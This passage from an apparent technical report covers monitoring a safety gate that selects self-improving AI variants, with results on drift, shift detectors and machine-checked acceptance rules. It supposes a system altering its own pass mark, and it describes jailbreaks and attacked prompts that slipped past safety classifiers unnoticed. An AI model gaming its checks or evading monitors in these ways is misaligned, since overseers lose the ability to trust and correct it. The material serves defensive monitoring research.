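Predictive values can reveal drift but not a gate going blind. In the three-type example, the share of accepted variants that were safe rose from 89% to 94% while the catch rate collapsed. A monitor tracking that share would correctly raise no alarm, since the share was improving. If blind-spot variants then left more descendants than safe ones, the share would start to fall, and the monitor should detect the fall well before safe variants became a minority.

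Retraining also affects how soon an alarm comes. Feng and colleagues describe retraining and monitoring as a kind of competition. Retraining corrected the predictions quickly after a small change, often preventing an alarm, but it was too slow to delay the alarm much after a large one.

They also tested their monitor on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using records from 2,434 patients. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020 when the model was fixed, but raised none when it was continually retrained. With retraining, the model's ability to rank patients by risk rose from 0.54 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The retrained model was thus reasonably calibrated but barely better than chance at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A gate could have the same weakness. If it gave every variant a risk score equal to the base rate, it would be perfectly calibrated but unable to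 tell risky variants from safe ones.

### Whether shift detectors notice a cleaner population

A shift detector needs no labels. It compares recent scores with a reference set and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Leong's detector uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two sets in the share of scores below any given value.

Leong tested the detector on four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased prompts, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and prompts with attack text added. Each combination ran 20 times with each of two window sizes, for 800 runs in total. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. In 86.8% of runs, the detector raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 prompts, the alarm came after 39.7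 changed prompts on average. The other runs had false alarms, but no run missed the change altogether.

Most of the changed prompts were harmful, so their scores usually differed clearly from those of the harmless prompts. The results therefore show that the method detects changed scores, but not that it detects a drop in a classifier's accuracy.

The detectors did badly when harmful prompts looked safe. Leong took 22 attacked prompts that DeBERTa had misclassified as safe and streamed them through the classifiers. DeBERTa's detector missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because the new scores resembled those of harmless prompts. The same prompts raised Llama Guard's scores, and its detector caught the change in 14 of 40 runs. The sample is small, and four of the prompts had lost their attack text because the program cut off long inputs.

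A shift detector might show that a population of model variants has cleaner scores, but it couldn't show why. In the three-type example, suppose detectably unsafe variants get high risk scores and all others get low ones. High scores then fall from 36% of candidates to 5.6% between the first two rounds, which would easily set off the detector even though the population is improving. If the blind spot were empty, they would fall from 40% to 6.6%, so the alarm would look the same. Later, as blind-spot variants grew from 6% to half of the population, the scores wouldn't change at all, so the detector would raise no alarm while the population got worse.

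Slow changes are harder to detect even when they affect the scores. In a simulation, the detector detected the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of inputs came from the changed group. A CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share, but only after about 930 inputs.

Harmless variety also causes false alarms. When Leong added code, creative writing and longer conversations to the ordinary prompts, the detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative mix brought it down to 2.6%. CUSUM raised false alarms on every stream in one run of the experiment but on only 6.6% in another. A shift alarm is therefore best used as a reason to audit sooner.

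### Machine-checked acceptance rules

Some failures come from the procedure around a test rather than from the test itself. A self-improving system might change its own pass mark, for example, or keep practicing on questions it has already seen. Soni describes a gate with five rules to prevent this:

- It accepts a change only if performance has strictly improved and the change has passed adversarial testing.
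- The system that proposes changes can't edit the acceptance criteria.
- The operator can undo any accepted change in one step.
- A change can't qualify on old tests alone, so some of the tests must be fresh.
- The decision depends on externally verified answers, not on the model's reported confidence.

A program checked these rules against all 72 input combinations the gate can receive in a simplified model. Soni also wrote five deliberately broken gates, one for each rule, and confirmed that the program found the fault in each. This applies seeding to the checker and guards against one that approves everything. The system's full test suite runs again on every change and grew from 122 to 563 tests as the system gained features.

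In a trial with a small language model, the changes that the gate accepted raised accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one change that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

The check covers how the gate handles its inputs, not whether those inputs are true. If the underlying test passes a flawed variant, the gate can follow all five rules and still accept it. New questions don't help if they test the same things as the old ones. Soni acknowledges that the proof excludes learned scoring, applies only to small models of the system, and had not yet been tested by outsiders.

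In Soni's separate test against malicious instructions, the system blocked all 432 attacks. By the rule of three, this result puts the miss rate for attacks drawn from the same source below about 0.7%, but it gives no such limit for new kinds of attack.

Another of Soni's rules could help with forgetting. The system may make its policy stricter automatically, but a person has to approve any change that loosens it. That would stop retraining from dropping a rule unnoticed, provided the operator can tell which changes loosen the gate. Telling them apart is easy with a single threshold or a list of blocked actions. A retrained neural network may become stricter on some variants and looser on others, so the operator would still need to test it on seeds and old failures to find where it has loosened.

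### Reading the signs together

No single measurement is enough to identify what is happening, but some combinations point clearly to one explanation. Each sign should be larger than sampling error could produce, and the operator should use the same audit method in every round.

| Signs | Likely state | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded catch rate, estimated catch rate among real candidates, and unsafe share in random audits all stay level | Settling | Keep auditing if the level is acceptable; otherwise add tests for the flaws that audits find |
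| Unsafe share in random audits keeps rising while the pass rate stays level | Drift toward less safety | Stop using recent survivors as parents, go back to a safer version, and add a test for the growing flaw |
| Unsafe share in random audits keeps falling, and the reserved test agrees | Drift toward more safety | Continue, but re-estimate the catch rate on current candidates |
| Pass rate rises and few rejected variants prove unsafe, but audits still find flaws among accepted ones | Blindness from a changed population | Add a different kind of test and apply it to existing survivors too |
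| Seeds or old failures start to pass after retraining | Blindness from forgetting | Restore the previous gate and put the old failures back into training |
| The gate's scores improve while the reserved test finds more flaws | Adaptation, leading to drift or blindness | Pause selection, check what the gate's scores have influenced, and audit at random |
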